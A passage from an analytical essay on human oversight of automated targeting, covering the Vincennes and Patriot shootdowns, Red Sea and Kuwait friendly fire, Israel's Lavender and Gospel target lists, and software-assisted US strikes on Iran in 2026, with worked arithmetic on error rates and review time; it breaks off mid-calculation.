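| 10:17 | New track 87 km away at 900 feet, sending a civilian code | An operator labels it "unknown assumed enemy" |
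| 10:18 | 81 km, 2,500 feet | Around this time, an operator checks the airline schedule |
| 10:19 | 74 km, 4,000 feet | The ship sends its first radio warning |
| 10:20 | 63 km, 6,160 feet, still only the civilian code | An operator reports a military code, "F-14" spreads over the headsets, and one of the ship's main guns jams |
| 10:21 | 54 km, 7,000 feet | The ship reports that it will fire at 37 km unless the aircraft turns away; an officer calls out that it may be an airliner |
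| 10:22 | 37 km, about 10,000 feet | The captain holds fire; some operators later remember a descent |
| 10:23 | 30 km, 11,230 feet | An operator begins reporting that the aircraft is descending, and the captain decides to fire |
| 10:24 | 22 km, 12,370 feet | The captain turns the firing key at 5 seconds past the minute |

Two missiles left the ship 17 seconds after the captain, Will Rogers, turned the key. They hit the Airbus 21 seconds later at 13,500 feet, while it was still climbing inside its assigned airway. All 290 people on board died.

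About three minutes before Rogers approved the shot, the commander of the American task force, aboard his flagship in Bahrain, had agreed to it on condition that Vincennes warn the aircraft first. According to the US Department of Defense, he did not have time to verify what the ship had told him. His approval therefore rested on the same false report as Rogers's.

General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, reviewed the findings and calculated that seven minutes and five seconds passed between the first detection and the decision to fire, that Rogers knew of a possible threat for about four of those minutes, and that he had less than one minute to decide as the aircraft came within ten nautical miles. Rogers had spent most of the time on the gunboats, which he considered the more immediate danger. His display stayed on them, and he relied on one officer's spoken summaries of what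 was in the air. Meanwhile, the ship was turning hard at 30 knots to bring its working gun to bear, and books and loose equipment fell from the desks around him.

### Where the false reports came from

The crew's misidentification of the airliner as an F-14 began with a radio signal. Military aircraft can answer a radar's query with codes that airliners lack, and the operator who identified aircraft on Vincennes had a separate device for reading these replies. He had to adjust its search range by hand to follow a target, and he had left it on Bandar Abbas. The device showed, probably once, a code that American intelligence connected with Iranian F-14s. A military aircraft on the ground there may have sent it, since a layer of air over the Gulf was carrying signals much farther than usual that morning. The ship's Aegis system, which matched replies to individual tracks, showed only the civilian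 code for the airliner throughout. But the operator announced an F-14, a colleague labelled the track as an F-14 on the large screen, and people then heard the label repeated from several directions.

The error about altitude is harder to explain. A petty officer who kept track of aircraft told the command team over the headsets that the contact was descending and speeding up. According to Crist, the petty officer's console would have shown it climbing. The large screens in front of Rogers could not display altitude in real time. The officer advising Rogers on air threats had the correct figure on his own console, but he passed on the spoken report without looking. He later testified that data "doesn't mean anything" to him because he reacted to people he knew to be reliable. Medical experts whom the investigators consulted suggested that the petty officer, under stress and sure that he was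 watching an attack, had unconsciously rejected the numbers that did not fit.

False beliefs about the aircraft persisted for some time after the shootdown. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, first announced that it had been diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside its normal air corridor. The Los Angeles Times article *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that the investigation contradicted all three claims.

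Reviewers disagreed about how much the altitude mattered. Crist thought that the last report of a rapid descent towards the ship "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought it unlikely to have been decisive, because only 20 to 30 seconds passed between the first such report and the decision to fire, and because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked. He also doubted that the F-14 label made much difference, because the contact would have remained an "assumed enemy" without it. If Crowe is right, correcting both errors would not have saved the airliner, and the fault lay more in what the rules counted as a threat.

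His own reasoning gives some support to this. The rules of engagement required positive identification before firing unless an aircraft showed hostile intent, but the orders also warned captains of suicide attackers who would behave normally until the last moment. Crowe wrote that an attacker might send a civilian code to disguise itself and would probably prefer to fly in an air corridor if that confused the ship. By this reasoning, the civilian code and the air corridor, the two best signs that the aircraft was an airliner, were weak evidence. Its crew could have shown that they were harmless by answering the radio or turning away, but the warnings were a poor test. Vincennes sent some of them on a military frequency, although the task force's briefing said that commercial aircraft would not answer there. It sent others on the civilian distress frequency, but the investigators found that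 their standard wording did not make clear which aircraft the ship was addressing.

Recent radio challenges also gave the crew a misleading reason to expect a warplane. In the month before, American ships in the region had challenged 150 aircraft by radio, of which 125 were Iranian military aircraft and two were commercial. But given the traffic at Bandar Abbas, an airliner should have remained a serious possibility. F-14s had flown one patrol a day from there over the previous week, while the airline schedule for that Sunday listed six departure times. This comparison understates the military traffic, because Iranian F-4 fighters also used the airport.

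One officer jumped up and told Rogers that the contact might be a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him, and the investigation records no further check. On the frigate Sides, about 18 nautical miles away, two sailors also thought the aircraft was a regular airline flight. They said they had told the officer directing the ship's weapons, who did not remember hearing it. The captain of Sides judged that the contact was no threat, partly because it would not pass close to his ship, it was sending out no radar signals, and F-14s had little ability to attack ships. He had about as long as Rogers to decide, but he was not in a gun battle and the aircraft was not flying towards him.

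The controls on Vincennes did not make the shot too easy either. One operator pressed the button requesting a guidance radar for the missiles more than twenty times, and Aegis rejected the requests because another officer had not finished authorizing the engagement. That officer repeatedly pressed the wrong buttons and received a message to select a weapon. He completed the sequence three seconds after Rogers turned the key. These steps could prevent an accidental launch, but they did not require anyone to check the report of a descending F-14 against the altitude and code already in the computer.

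Before that, human approval had delayed the shot. Rogers had told the task force that he would fire at 20 nautical miles, but he held off when the aircraft reached that distance because the ship had detected no radar signals typical of a fighter. A machine programmed to fire on any assumed enemy at that distance would have shot the Airbus down more than a minute earlier.

### The aftermath in the Navy

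Crowe held Iran mainly responsible because its gunboats had started the fight and its controllers had let an airliner take off towards it. He found no culpable conduct aboard Vincennes. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci promised to modify the displays of critical information on approaching targets and to give Aegis operators psychological tests, but that nobody was disciplined. Crist had reported an administrative censure of one person, but the US Department of Defense told him to withdraw it.

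The recommendations focused on getting correct information to the captain. Crowe suggested that the large screens show whether a contact was climbing or descending, and that a senior officer confirm any important report that arrived just before a decision to fire. Crist planned to correct the order under which crews labelled all tracks from Iran as assumed enemies. He also wanted the Navy to study how stress affects people who run complex ships, and to include the effects of overload in its battle simulations.

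Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* summed up the early leaks from the inquiry in its headline. The tapes largely support that verdict, but the Aegis displays were also partly at fault. Aegis had the right altitude and showed it as a small number on individual consoles, but the screens that the senior officers watched left it out. Crowe acknowledged this problem when he recommended more work on the displays, although he insisted that the system had performed as designed.

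### The Patriot shootdowns

In the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, unlike in 1988, the error began with the system rather than the crew. Patriot is an American ground-based system of radars and missile launchers that can shoot down aircraft and missiles. During the invasion of Iraq its task was to stop ballistic missiles. Its crews had no assigned role against aircraft, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

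On the night of 22 March, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The pilot had just begun his descent when a Patriot missile hit the aircraft at nearly 18,000 feet and killed both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) explains that the Patriot computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile coming directly at the battery. The Patriot crew queried the aircraft's transponder, received no answer and fired in self-defence. They had about one minute to decide and complied with their rules of engagement.

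The computer identified such missiles mainly by how they flew. Its criteria were very broad because they covered the many types in use worldwide, so an aircraft descending towards a runway near the battery could meet them. The British board thought the criteria should have been based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. It also concluded that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's flight path was about to change. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had practised against generic threats but had not practised recognizing false alarms.

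Several other safeguards had already failed. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably in its power supply, that gave no warning in the cockpit. Nobody had loaded the battery's second set of identification codes, an unencrypted set used by all coalition aircraft. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached their headquarters by radio through a neighbouring unit and could not see the wider picture of aircraft in the area. The people who planned the return route had not taken the position of the Patriot batteries into account.

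The crew therefore had a minute to decide whether the computer was right to classify the object as a missile, and almost nothing to check the classification against. They could see that the object had not answered an identification query, but the computer used a missing answer as one of its criteria for identifying missiles, so this added little independent evidence.

In April a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot, whom Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* identifies as Lieutenant Nathan White. This time the system had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon. The board's full report is classified, and its public summary contains no timeline for this case, so it is less clear than for the Tornado how long the crew had to act and exactly what part they played in the launch.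 In a third incident, a Patriot mistakenly tracked an American fighter, which then bombed the battery's radar, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*.

The board described Patriot's operation as "largely automatic". That suited defence against a heavy missile attack, when a crew would have too many targets to judge. But Iraq fired few missiles at the areas Patriot defended. The batteries engaged nine in about 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties.

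Those two numbers explain why a very reliable classifier can still be dangerous. Suppose that Patriot recognized all nine missiles and mistook only one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile. Then

false missile labels = 41,000 × 1/10,000 ≈ 4

and about 4 of the 13 objects labelled as missiles, almost a third, would have been friendly aircraft. At one mistake in 1,000 sorties, there would be 41 false labels against nine correct ones. The actual record was nine missiles and two friendly aircraft fired on, or nearly one mistake in five. Among hundreds of incoming missiles, two mistakes would have been a small fraction, and a crew would have been right to trust the label. In Iraq the same trust was misplaced because the sky was full of friends.

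A crew decided to launch the missile that destroyed the Tornado. They accepted Patriot's label for the aircraft, as their training had taught them to. This was automation bias, which laboratory experiments also reproduce. SpaceNews read the board as saying that the Army had given Patriot too much autonomy, which is partly fair, since the board asked for more operator involvement and control. But an extra approval step would have changed little if the people approving had the same training and the same screen.

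The board also criticised the wider system. It wrote that the poor performance of the encrypted transponders was "not exactly a surprise", because exercises had shown it many times. Its members were puzzled why nobody had fixed it. They also found that the military assumed its radars routinely shared and matched their data when they were far from able to, which could leave a Patriot battery largely on its own.

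The American board recommended repairing the transponder system, creating safe corridors for returning aircraft, and changing Patriot's software, displays and training so that operators could oversee its main actions. It expected future wars to be more demanding, with crews fighting aircraft and missiles at the same time. In Britain, the head of the RAF's Strike Command called for narrower changes: a check of every aircraft's transponder after take-off, and a cockpit warning if a Tornado's transponder failed. The Ministry of Defence said in 2004 that it was implementing the recommendations.

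### What would have helped each crew

Rogers's advisers should have believed their computer, which showed a climbing aircraft with a civilian code, but the Patriot crew should have doubted theirs. A general instruction to trust the system would have prevented the first disaster and encouraged the second, and an instruction to distrust it would have had the opposite effect.

Neither crew tested the claim in front of them. On the Vincennes this would have taken a few seconds, because the altitude was on a console beside the man repeating the false report. A display that flagged the contradiction might have been enough, though that would have been a form of added automation. The Patriot crew needed outside information, such as a track from another radar showing where the aircraft had come from. They could also have waited for part of their minute to see whether the object kept flying like a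 missile. Waiting was risky, because a real anti-radiation missile might have destroyed the radar and killed people around it.

| | Vincennes | Patriot battery and the Tornado |
|---|---|---|
| What the computer held | A climbing aircraft with a civilian code | An incoming anti-radiation missile |
| What the crew believed | A descending F-14 | An incoming anti-radiation missile |
| Time to decide | About four minutes from the captain's first warning, under one at the end | About one minute |
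| Who decided to fire | The captain, with the task force commander's agreement | The battery's crew |
| Cheapest check they missed | Reading the altitude on a console | Waiting for the flight path to change |

These cases also show that factors other than a weapon's speed can shorten the time for a decision. A Patriot crew facing a real missile could have done little to extend the minute it had, but the Airbus was flying at less than 200 metres a second. Rogers had so little time because he was fighting boats and wanted to fire before a supposed fighter could launch a missile, and because the aircraft's true identity never reached him. If the gunboats had been gone and he had had the altitude on his screen, the same four minutes could have been enough for a real review.

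### The Red Sea and Kuwait

Since late 2023, ships in the Red Sea have given these defences their longest modern test. The Houthis, an armed movement that controls much of northern Yemen, have attacked merchant ships and warships there with drones, cruise missiles and ballistic missiles. The time available to respond varies widely. A propeller-driven drone flying at 50 metres a second, first seen at the same 28 kilometres as the missile in the earlier calculation, takes more than nine minutes to arrive, so a crew can often identify it before shooting. In January 2024, however, a cruise missile got through the outer defences of the US destroyer Gravely, and the ship's Phalanx gun shot it down roughly a mile away. At 290 metres a second, a missile covers that distance in less than six seconds, so only a gun already set to automatic was likely to help.

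The long campaign also led to a mistake similar to the earlier ones. On 22 December 2024 the US cruiser Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 from the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. Both aviators ejected and survived. The cruiser had been defending the carrier group against Houthi drones and missiles, and its crew mistook the returning jet for a cruise missile. Aegis had improved a great deal since 1988, but the captain still relied on his team to tell him when he was wrong. A Navy investigation that became public a year later cited the team's failure to challenge him forcefully enough and too little joint training within the carrier group.

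Events in the Red Sea show that the problem behind the 2003 Patriot shootdowns persists wherever friendly aircraft return through the same airspace as enemy missiles. They are not evidence that such errors are common, since ships there dealt with hundreds of threats. A captain who waited too long to fire could also have lost a crew of more than 300.

Friendly fire recurred on a larger scale in March 2026, when Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15E fighters during an Iranian attack with aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected and survived, according to Ryan's *Three U.S. F-15Es Downed in Kuwait; All Aircrew Recovered*. Kuwait acknowledged the mistake, and US Central Command said it was investigating the cause, the Associated Press reported in *US Says Kuwait Mistakenly Shot Down 3 American Fighter Jets* (2026). Until investigators establish who or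 what identified the jets as hostile, it will remain unclear whether the Kuwaiti crews acted on a false identification they were given, as the Patriot crew did in 2003, or misidentified the jets themselves. The attack combined aircraft and missiles, the kind of fight in which the Defense Science Board had wanted operators to have more control.

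## Israel's machine-made target lists in Gaza

Israeli officers who approved strikes on suspected militants' homes in Gaza after the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023 had more time than a ship's crew facing an incoming missile, because the suspects often stayed in one place all night. Even so, one officer said he spent about 20 seconds checking each name that software had flagged. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) deny that they choose targets in this way.

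The main source for the 20-second check is *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call. He interviewed six anonymous intelligence officers who had served in the war and had used AI to produce targets. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* cautions that outsiders cannot fully judge such claims unless the IDF gives them access to its systems.

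### How a score becomes a target

Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, suggests buildings and other objects to attack, while Lavender suggests people. Both are decision support systems, since neither fires weapons.

The IDF first used Gospel in an operation in 2021. According to RUSI, its reported inputs include drone footage, intercepted communications and data on how people and groups move. Aviv Kochavi, a former Israeli military chief, said the IDF once produced 50 targets a year in Gaza and the machine then produced 100 in one day, according to *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026). OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reported that Israeli forces had struck more than 22,000 targets by mid-December 2023. That is over 300 a day, but it is unclear how many of the targets Gospel suggested.

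The officers said engineers gave Lavender data on known members of Hamas and of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. The software learned which traits these people shared and searched for those traits in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. Rainer Rehak, a computer scientist interviewed in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, calls the method positive-unlabeled learning. The training data includes confirmed members and many people whose status is unknown, but no confirmed civilians.

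The IDF has not published the characteristics that Lavender uses. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, describes a similar machine and gives examples such as belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. These are weak signs of militancy in a war, because displaced civilians also move house and borrow phones. Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four digital tools the IDF uses in Gaza rely on faulty data and inexact approximations.

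Lavender gives almost every resident a rating from 1 to 100. Officers choose a cut-off, and everyone who scores above it becomes a candidate for attack, so one person can add thousands of names by changing a single number. B., a senior officer, told Abraham that the army attacked at a lower cut-off on days when it had run out of targets, and that the list reached 37,000 people at its peak. When officers defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the software also began to list police and civil defence workers. The training data may be partly why, as another source said it included employees of Hamas's Internal Security Ministry whom he did not consider militants.

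Officers then entered the names into tracking software, including a program called "Where's Daddy?", which alerted them when a suspect appeared to have come home. An officer marked the house for bombing, and the staff chose a bomb and considered how many civilians it might kill. One source said he had added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen.

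### The 20-second check

In earlier wars, the IDF bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders. An officer had to cross-check the evidence that a man was senior, find his address and establish when he was there. Several people discussed each case and a legal adviser approved it, according to Guardian interviews relayed in Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza*. This process was practical for a few dozen names. After 7 October, Abraham's sources said, the IDF decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a target for such attacks, regardless of rank.

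About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected and found it was right about 90 per cent of them. The army then let officers adopt the lists without examining the intelligence on each person. To confirm the identity of junior suspects, officers only had to check that the target was a man, because the armed wings of both groups have no women. B. said he could do this by listening to the target's voice. He spent 20 seconds on each target, checked dozens a day and felt that he added nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval".

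Someone still had to consider the harm to civilians before a strike, but two sources said that in the first weeks commanders set a fixed limit of 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. B. recalled that the limit fell to five after a week, which made it hard to bomb a house with a whole family inside, and that commanders later raised it.

Some of the officers defended the practice. B. trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Another thought that verifying a junior militant was not worth an officer's time, and accepted that some strikes would kill the wrong people. Their testimony makes it more believable that the check was short, since they had little reason to make a procedure they defended sound careless.

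### The military's reply

In April 2024 the IDF told the Guardian that Lavender was simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives it could attack. It said it used no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. It also said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definition of a target. Commanders must then assess each strike individually, not by category, weighing the expected military advantage against the expected harm to civilians based on what they know beforehand.

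The IDF also said that unguided bombs are standard in developed militaries, that aircraft computers calculate where trained pilots should release them, and that the clear majority of its munitions are precision-guided. It accused Hamas of placing fighters and weapons among civilians, and it rejected outright the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

In June 2024 the IDF (2024) published a longer explanation, which it last updated on 19 October 2026. It says an analyst investigates what a tool suggests, an authorized intelligence officer approves the target, and an operational commander decides whether to strike after considering legal and humanitarian advice. The IDF also says that neither Gospel nor Lavender may be the sole basis for identifying a target, and that both tools reduce errors by giving analysts easier access to relevant and up-to-date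 intelligence.

Much of this reply concerns what the rules require. That part could be true alongside the officers' accounts of what they did, since an officer can skip an examination that a directive demands. The IDF's claim that it uses no AI to predict who is a terrorist is harder to reconcile with the other evidence. In a 2023 lecture, the head of Unit 8200's AI centre described a tool that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants, and said it had identified Hamas missile squad commanders in 2021. Abraham does not quote him naming Lavender, but the IDF's denial covers any such tool. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) adds that the IDF does not appear to deny using technology to produce targets on a large scale.

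### What has come out since

By late 2026 the IDF had not confirmed the 20-second check, and Abraham had not withdrawn it. The two sides had moved closer on the civilian limits. The New York Times traced them to an order issued at 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023, which let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that risked up to 20 civilian deaths. The IDF denied giving sweeping permission. It said its thresholds determine which level of command must approve a strike, and that the commander must still judge whether the harm is excessive. A defence of the IDF in The Cipher Brief argues that thresholds protect civilians by sending riskier strikes to more senior officers. This is right about strikes above the limit, but below it the protection depends on how seriously the junior commander judged the harm, and the officers who spoke to Abraham said that nobody weighed these cases one by one.

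In September 2026 Abraham and Rachel Szor released *NAZA*, a documentary with 24 anonymous Israeli witnesses. One of them put Lavender's error rate at 15 per cent and said the system had attributed 60,000 to 70,000 phone numbers to Hamas members. These figures may differ from the earlier ones only because one person can have several phones and the cut-off kept changing. Abraham reported both sets, so neither independently confirms the other. The Times of Israel's *NAZA's claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave* criticizes the film-makers for not asking the IDF for a response before release, for making it hard to tell the speakers apart, and for adding words to the subtitles that the witnesses had not spoken.

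The IDF answered the film on 1 October with seven points, reproduced in *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film* (Ben Kimon, 2026). Among other things, it said that AI had never independently selected targets, that no binding directive had ever automatically authorized strikes risking a fixed number of civilians, and that its assessments of past strikes had led to reviews of hundreds of incidents. It also argued that the witnesses mostly knew only the early intelligence stages and were guessing about later approval. The film-makers reply that some of their sources took part in final authorizations, according to *Israeli Soldiers Describe How Palestinian Families Came to Be Counted* (2026).

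The IDF's objection somewhat weakens claims about what senior commanders approved, but it does much less to weaken B.'s account of the 20-second check, which was part of the intelligence stage and which he said he had carried out himself.

Veterans told Haaretz in October 2026 that reservists who had never served in intelligence joined the army's Targeting Directorate to look for low-ranking targets, according to Common Dreams' *IDF Vets*. One said that anyone who displayed Hamas symbols on Facebook became a target. Their testimony supports Abraham's account of the pressure to find junior targets, but it also means that people could compile a careless list without Lavender.

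### What a 10 per cent error rate does

Suppose that software lists 10,000 people and that one in ten is not a militant. Reviewers go through the list and, to keep the example simple, never remove a real militant by mistake. (The numbers are invented.) Then

wrong names left = names listed × error rate × (1 − share of errors caught)

| Share of errors the reviewers catch | Wrong names left | Share of the remaining list that is wrong |
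|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 10% |
| 20% | 800 | 8.2% |
| 50% | 500 | 5.3% |
| 90% | 100 | 1.1% |

The share of errors that reviewers catch depends on what they check. If 200 of the 1,000 wrong names belong to women, a perfect check that each target is male catches those 200 but leaves 800 civilian men on the list, even if reviewers spend ten minutes on it. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a Hamas member had given his phone to a son, a brother or some other man, which reviewers cannot detect by checking whether the voice is male.

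Ten per cent of 37,000 is 3,700 people. This is not a count of deaths, because the IDF did not bomb everyone on the list. The rate is also uncertain. If the sample contained 300 people, chance alone means the true rate could plausibly have been from about 7 to 13 per cent.

A bigger problem is that an error rate measured at one cut-off does not hold at another. Suppose officers lower the cut-off and add 10,000 people with weaker scores, of whom 3,000 are not militants. The list now contains 4,000 wrong names out of 20,000, so the error rate has doubled to 20 per cent without any change to the software. If the army lowered the cut-off on slow days, as B. said, it could learn little from its sample about the people it added.

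A wrong name also undermines the later judgment about civilian harm. A commander who accepts ten civilian deaths to kill a militant is weighing those deaths against a military gain. If the man is not a militant, the strike brings no military gain and kills eleven civilians.

### Hours to decide

B. said that at 5 a.m. the air force would bomb the houses his team had marked. If a suspect came home at 11 p.m., the staff had nearly six hours to recheck his case. They could have checked even earlier whether he belonged to Hamas, since this did not depend on his being at home.

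B.'s own workload does not explain the 20 seconds either. If "dozens" of checks a day meant sixty, they took him 20 minutes a day. At five minutes each, they would have taken five hours, which fits into one shift unless he had many other duties. Checking all 37,000 names on the full list for 20 minutes each would take about 12,300 hours, which fifty analysts working ten hours a day could finish in 25 days. But if the older, more thorough procedure took eight hours a name, they would need more than a year and a half.

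The IDF therefore probably could not have examined every junior suspect as closely as it once examined senior commanders, at least not in the first months. But it could have spent far more than 20 seconds on each, or attacked fewer people. It was short of review capacity mainly because its commanders had made every member a target and kept asking for more targets. According to B., they shouted at his team to bring new ones.

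The researcher Amy Neustein argues that Israel was under time pressure. In an opinion article summarized in Lebanon24's *من يختار الأهداف في غزة؟*, she points out that Hamas held more than 240 hostages and that the United States and European governments were pressing Israel to shorten the war. She also thinks that checking everything by hand might have pushed the army towards less precise methods. These pressures were real, but they still allowed weeks or months. Her argument is also stronger for Hamas's commanders, whose loss might have forced a deal over the hostages, than for the junior suspects who received the shortest check.

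A few strikes were more urgent. On 31 October 2023 the IDF bombed occupied buildings in the Jabalia refugee camp to kill Ibrahim Biari, a commander who was in a tunnel below. A veteran told Haaretz that officers believed Biari was directing attacks on Israeli troops at that moment, and that they did not know which building he was under. Another veteran said the decision still went up to the chief of staff.

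### When a short last check is enough

A final check can be both quick and careful. If analysts have studied a headquarters for weeks, a commander may need only 20 seconds to confirm that no bus has stopped outside. The IDF says that an analyst and an intelligence officer examine a target before the commander sees it, so the procedure it describes allows for checks of this kind.

The arithmetic supports this. If an earlier examination removes 95 per cent of the 1,000 wrong names in the example, 50 are left, and a brief check that catches a fifth of those leaves 40. Without the earlier examination, the brief check leaves 800. The calculation assumes that the second reviewer has evidence the first did not. If both rely on the same phone record, they will tend to miss the same people, much as the Patriot crew in 2003 could find little evidence to weigh against their computer's label.

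For junior suspects, though, Abraham's sources described no earlier examination of the individual. The army had tested a sample, which shows how often the software is wrong but not which of the other names are wrong. The later stages may not have included such an examination either. According to defence officials cited in Ynet's *IDF: Hundreds of Gaza targets rejected*, reviewers had disqualified hundreds of potential targets because of the expected harm to civilians or the possible presence of hostages. Neither reason involves checking whether the suspect was a militant.

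Even a thorough check cannot establish in advance who will be in a house on a given night. A soldier in *NAZA* recalled that the military bombed a Palestinian man's apartment after he had gone out and left his phone at home. The soldier said the man's two young daughters were inside and both died. The account rests on one anonymous witness, but Abraham's earlier sources also described strikes on homes that the target had already left. A final check could have revealed the man's absence only if the officer had evidence of his location from a source other than his phone.

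## The United States' air campaign against Iran in 2026

Staff officers in the American war against Iran also worked from target lists that software had helped compile. Planners had long studied these targets, most of which were military sites, and many would still be in the same place a week later. This campaign should therefore have left time for human decisions, if conventional war does. Yet on its first day, 28 February 2026, two American missiles hit a school in the southern town of Minab.

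### How Maven turns data into targets

The Maven Smart System combines intelligence from many sources in one program, including satellite images, intercepted signals and public material such as social media posts. 24ur's *Kako je 'veriga ubijanja' za vojaški cilj izbrala šolo*, a Slovenian summary of a Bloomberg investigation, puts the number of data sources at more than 150. The Economist's *Intelligence software led to military targeting machines* describes how the system could combine two of them. If an Iranian writes on Telegram that a missile launcher has just driven past his house, Maven can match the message with data from satellites that detect emissions from Iranian military radios. Neither clue alone would justify a strike, but together they may point to a launcher.

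The software can then propose the launcher as a target, work out which weapon is best placed to hit it, and assess the damage afterwards. During the Iran campaign it also supplied coordinates and ranked its suggested targets by importance, according to Hvylya, which cites The Washington Post. The ranking formula is not public. Such tools also give each target a confidence level, based only on the data they hold. If every record describes a site as a naval base, the software will probably rate it with high confidence even if the site has since become something else.

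Maven also ran Claude, whose maker, Anthropic, was in dispute with the Pentagon over limits on its use. Unlike image-recognition software, which labels objects in pictures, a language model can summarize intercepted conversations, compare reports and answer an officer's questions in ordinary English. Accounts of what Claude did in this war differ. The Economist reported that Maven used it to some extent, though not to identify objects in imagery. Lyngaas cites sources who said it sifted data and flagged potential targets. Both could be right if Claude handled text while other software handled pictures, but neither account distinguishes Claude's contribution from that of Maven's other software.

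Rudaw relays a Washington Post report that Maven went from processing fewer than 100 targets a day to 5,000 after language models were added. These figures measure the software's capacity, not how many targets officers approved. American forces struck about 500 targets a day in the first ten days of the war. If officers really received ten times that many from Maven, its ranking had a large effect on which ones they looked at.

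US Central Command (CENTCOM), headquartered in Tampa, Florida, approves the strikes. Its intelligence staff keeps a database of thousands of possible targets, along with no-strike lists of schools, hospitals and similar sites. A specialist matches munitions to targets, and lawyers review the result. A former commander told The Economist that lawyers explain the consequences of a strike but do not forbid it. The operations staff then puts the targets into its daily orders.

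According to The Economist, humans approve each target except in extreme circumstances, such as defending against many incoming missiles. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, said that people would always decide what to shoot and when, RTÉ reported.

### The exercises before the war

The best-known figures about Maven come from the US Army. In an exercise, 20 soldiers using the system handled as much targeting work as 2,000 people had during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare*. The new goal was 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds. A classified study had a more modest result, according to Joe O'Callaghan, a retired colonel who led Maven's development at one of the Army's corps. He said it found that staffs could plan an operation on the scale of the Iraq war with a tenth of the people.

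One figure is a hundredfold saving and the other tenfold, presumably because they measure different kinds of work. Neither includes the number of mistakes. If the same 20 soldiers had to meet the hourly goal, each would have

20 × 3,600 seconds ÷ 1,000 decisions = 72 seconds per decision.

That may be enough time for a tactical decision such as moving a drone, but it is very little for judging whether a building is a barracks. Hehir (2026), in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, writes that the United States reportedly aims at 1,000 strikes in an hour. This is probably the same goal, with "decisions" changed to "strikes". Vision of Humanity treats the goal as seemingly achieved because Cooper said that AI could turn work that took hours or days into seconds. Cooper was describing the speed of some processes and did not say how many decisions were made.

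The exercise figures also leave out the extra candidate targets that faster software sends to reviewers. General Michael Kurilla, who ran CENTCOM before Cooper, said the military needed more people to review and approve targets as its data analysis improved.

### A thousand targets in 24 hours

General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said on 2 March that American forces had struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours (transcript in Iran Watch, *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*, 2026). A CENTCOM fact sheet quoted in The Hans India's *US blitz hits 1,000 Iran military sites* gives the same figure.

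Caine described the attack as the result of months, and in some cases years, of deliberate planning against this set of targets. He said that aircraft and long-range weapons had neutralized "hundreds of pre-planned targets", but he was speaking 57 hours into the war and gave no figure for the first day alone. The share of the first thousand targets that officers had examined in advance is therefore unknown. It was probably large, because planners had to assign targets to the opening wave of more than 100 aircraft before take-off. But Kurilla said he had built a system that could "dynamically prosecute" over 1,000 targets every 24 hours, and that Cooper was using the same system against Iran. The phrase "dynamically prosecute" suggests that CENTCOM could also handle large numbers of targets found on the day.

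The United States struck targets much faster on the first day than over the campaign as a whole. CENTCOM counted more than 5,000 targets in the first ten days, according to Kurdistan24's *CENTCOM Reports Strikes on Over 5,000 Iranian Targets in First Ten Days* (2026), and Kurdistan24's *CENTCOM* (2026) gives more than 7,800 by 18 March. The table also includes the figure for the first 96 hours from Cameron Stanley's court declaration.

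| Period | Targets struck by US forces | Average interval between targets |
|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | over 1,000 | 86 seconds |
| First 96 hours | about 2,000 | 173 seconds |
| First ten days | over 5,000 | 173 seconds |
| To 18 March | over 7,800 | about 200 seconds |

Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, also estimated 1,000 targets a day in the first days, but its estimate combines American and Israeli strikes. None of these counts comes with a definition of "target". If CENTCOM counted ten buildings on one base as ten targets, a commander could have approved all ten in one decision.

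### The 86-second figure

An essay in War on the Rocks on AI and oversight divides the first day by its 1,000 strikes and concludes that the tempo leaves "roughly eighty-six seconds per targeting decision". That figure is the average time between strikes. It would equal the time available for each decision only if a single team examined every target, one after another, on the day of the attack.

Several teams can work at once. If each review takes 20 minutes, the number needed is

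1,000 targets × 20 minutes ÷ 1,440 minutes in a day = 13.9,

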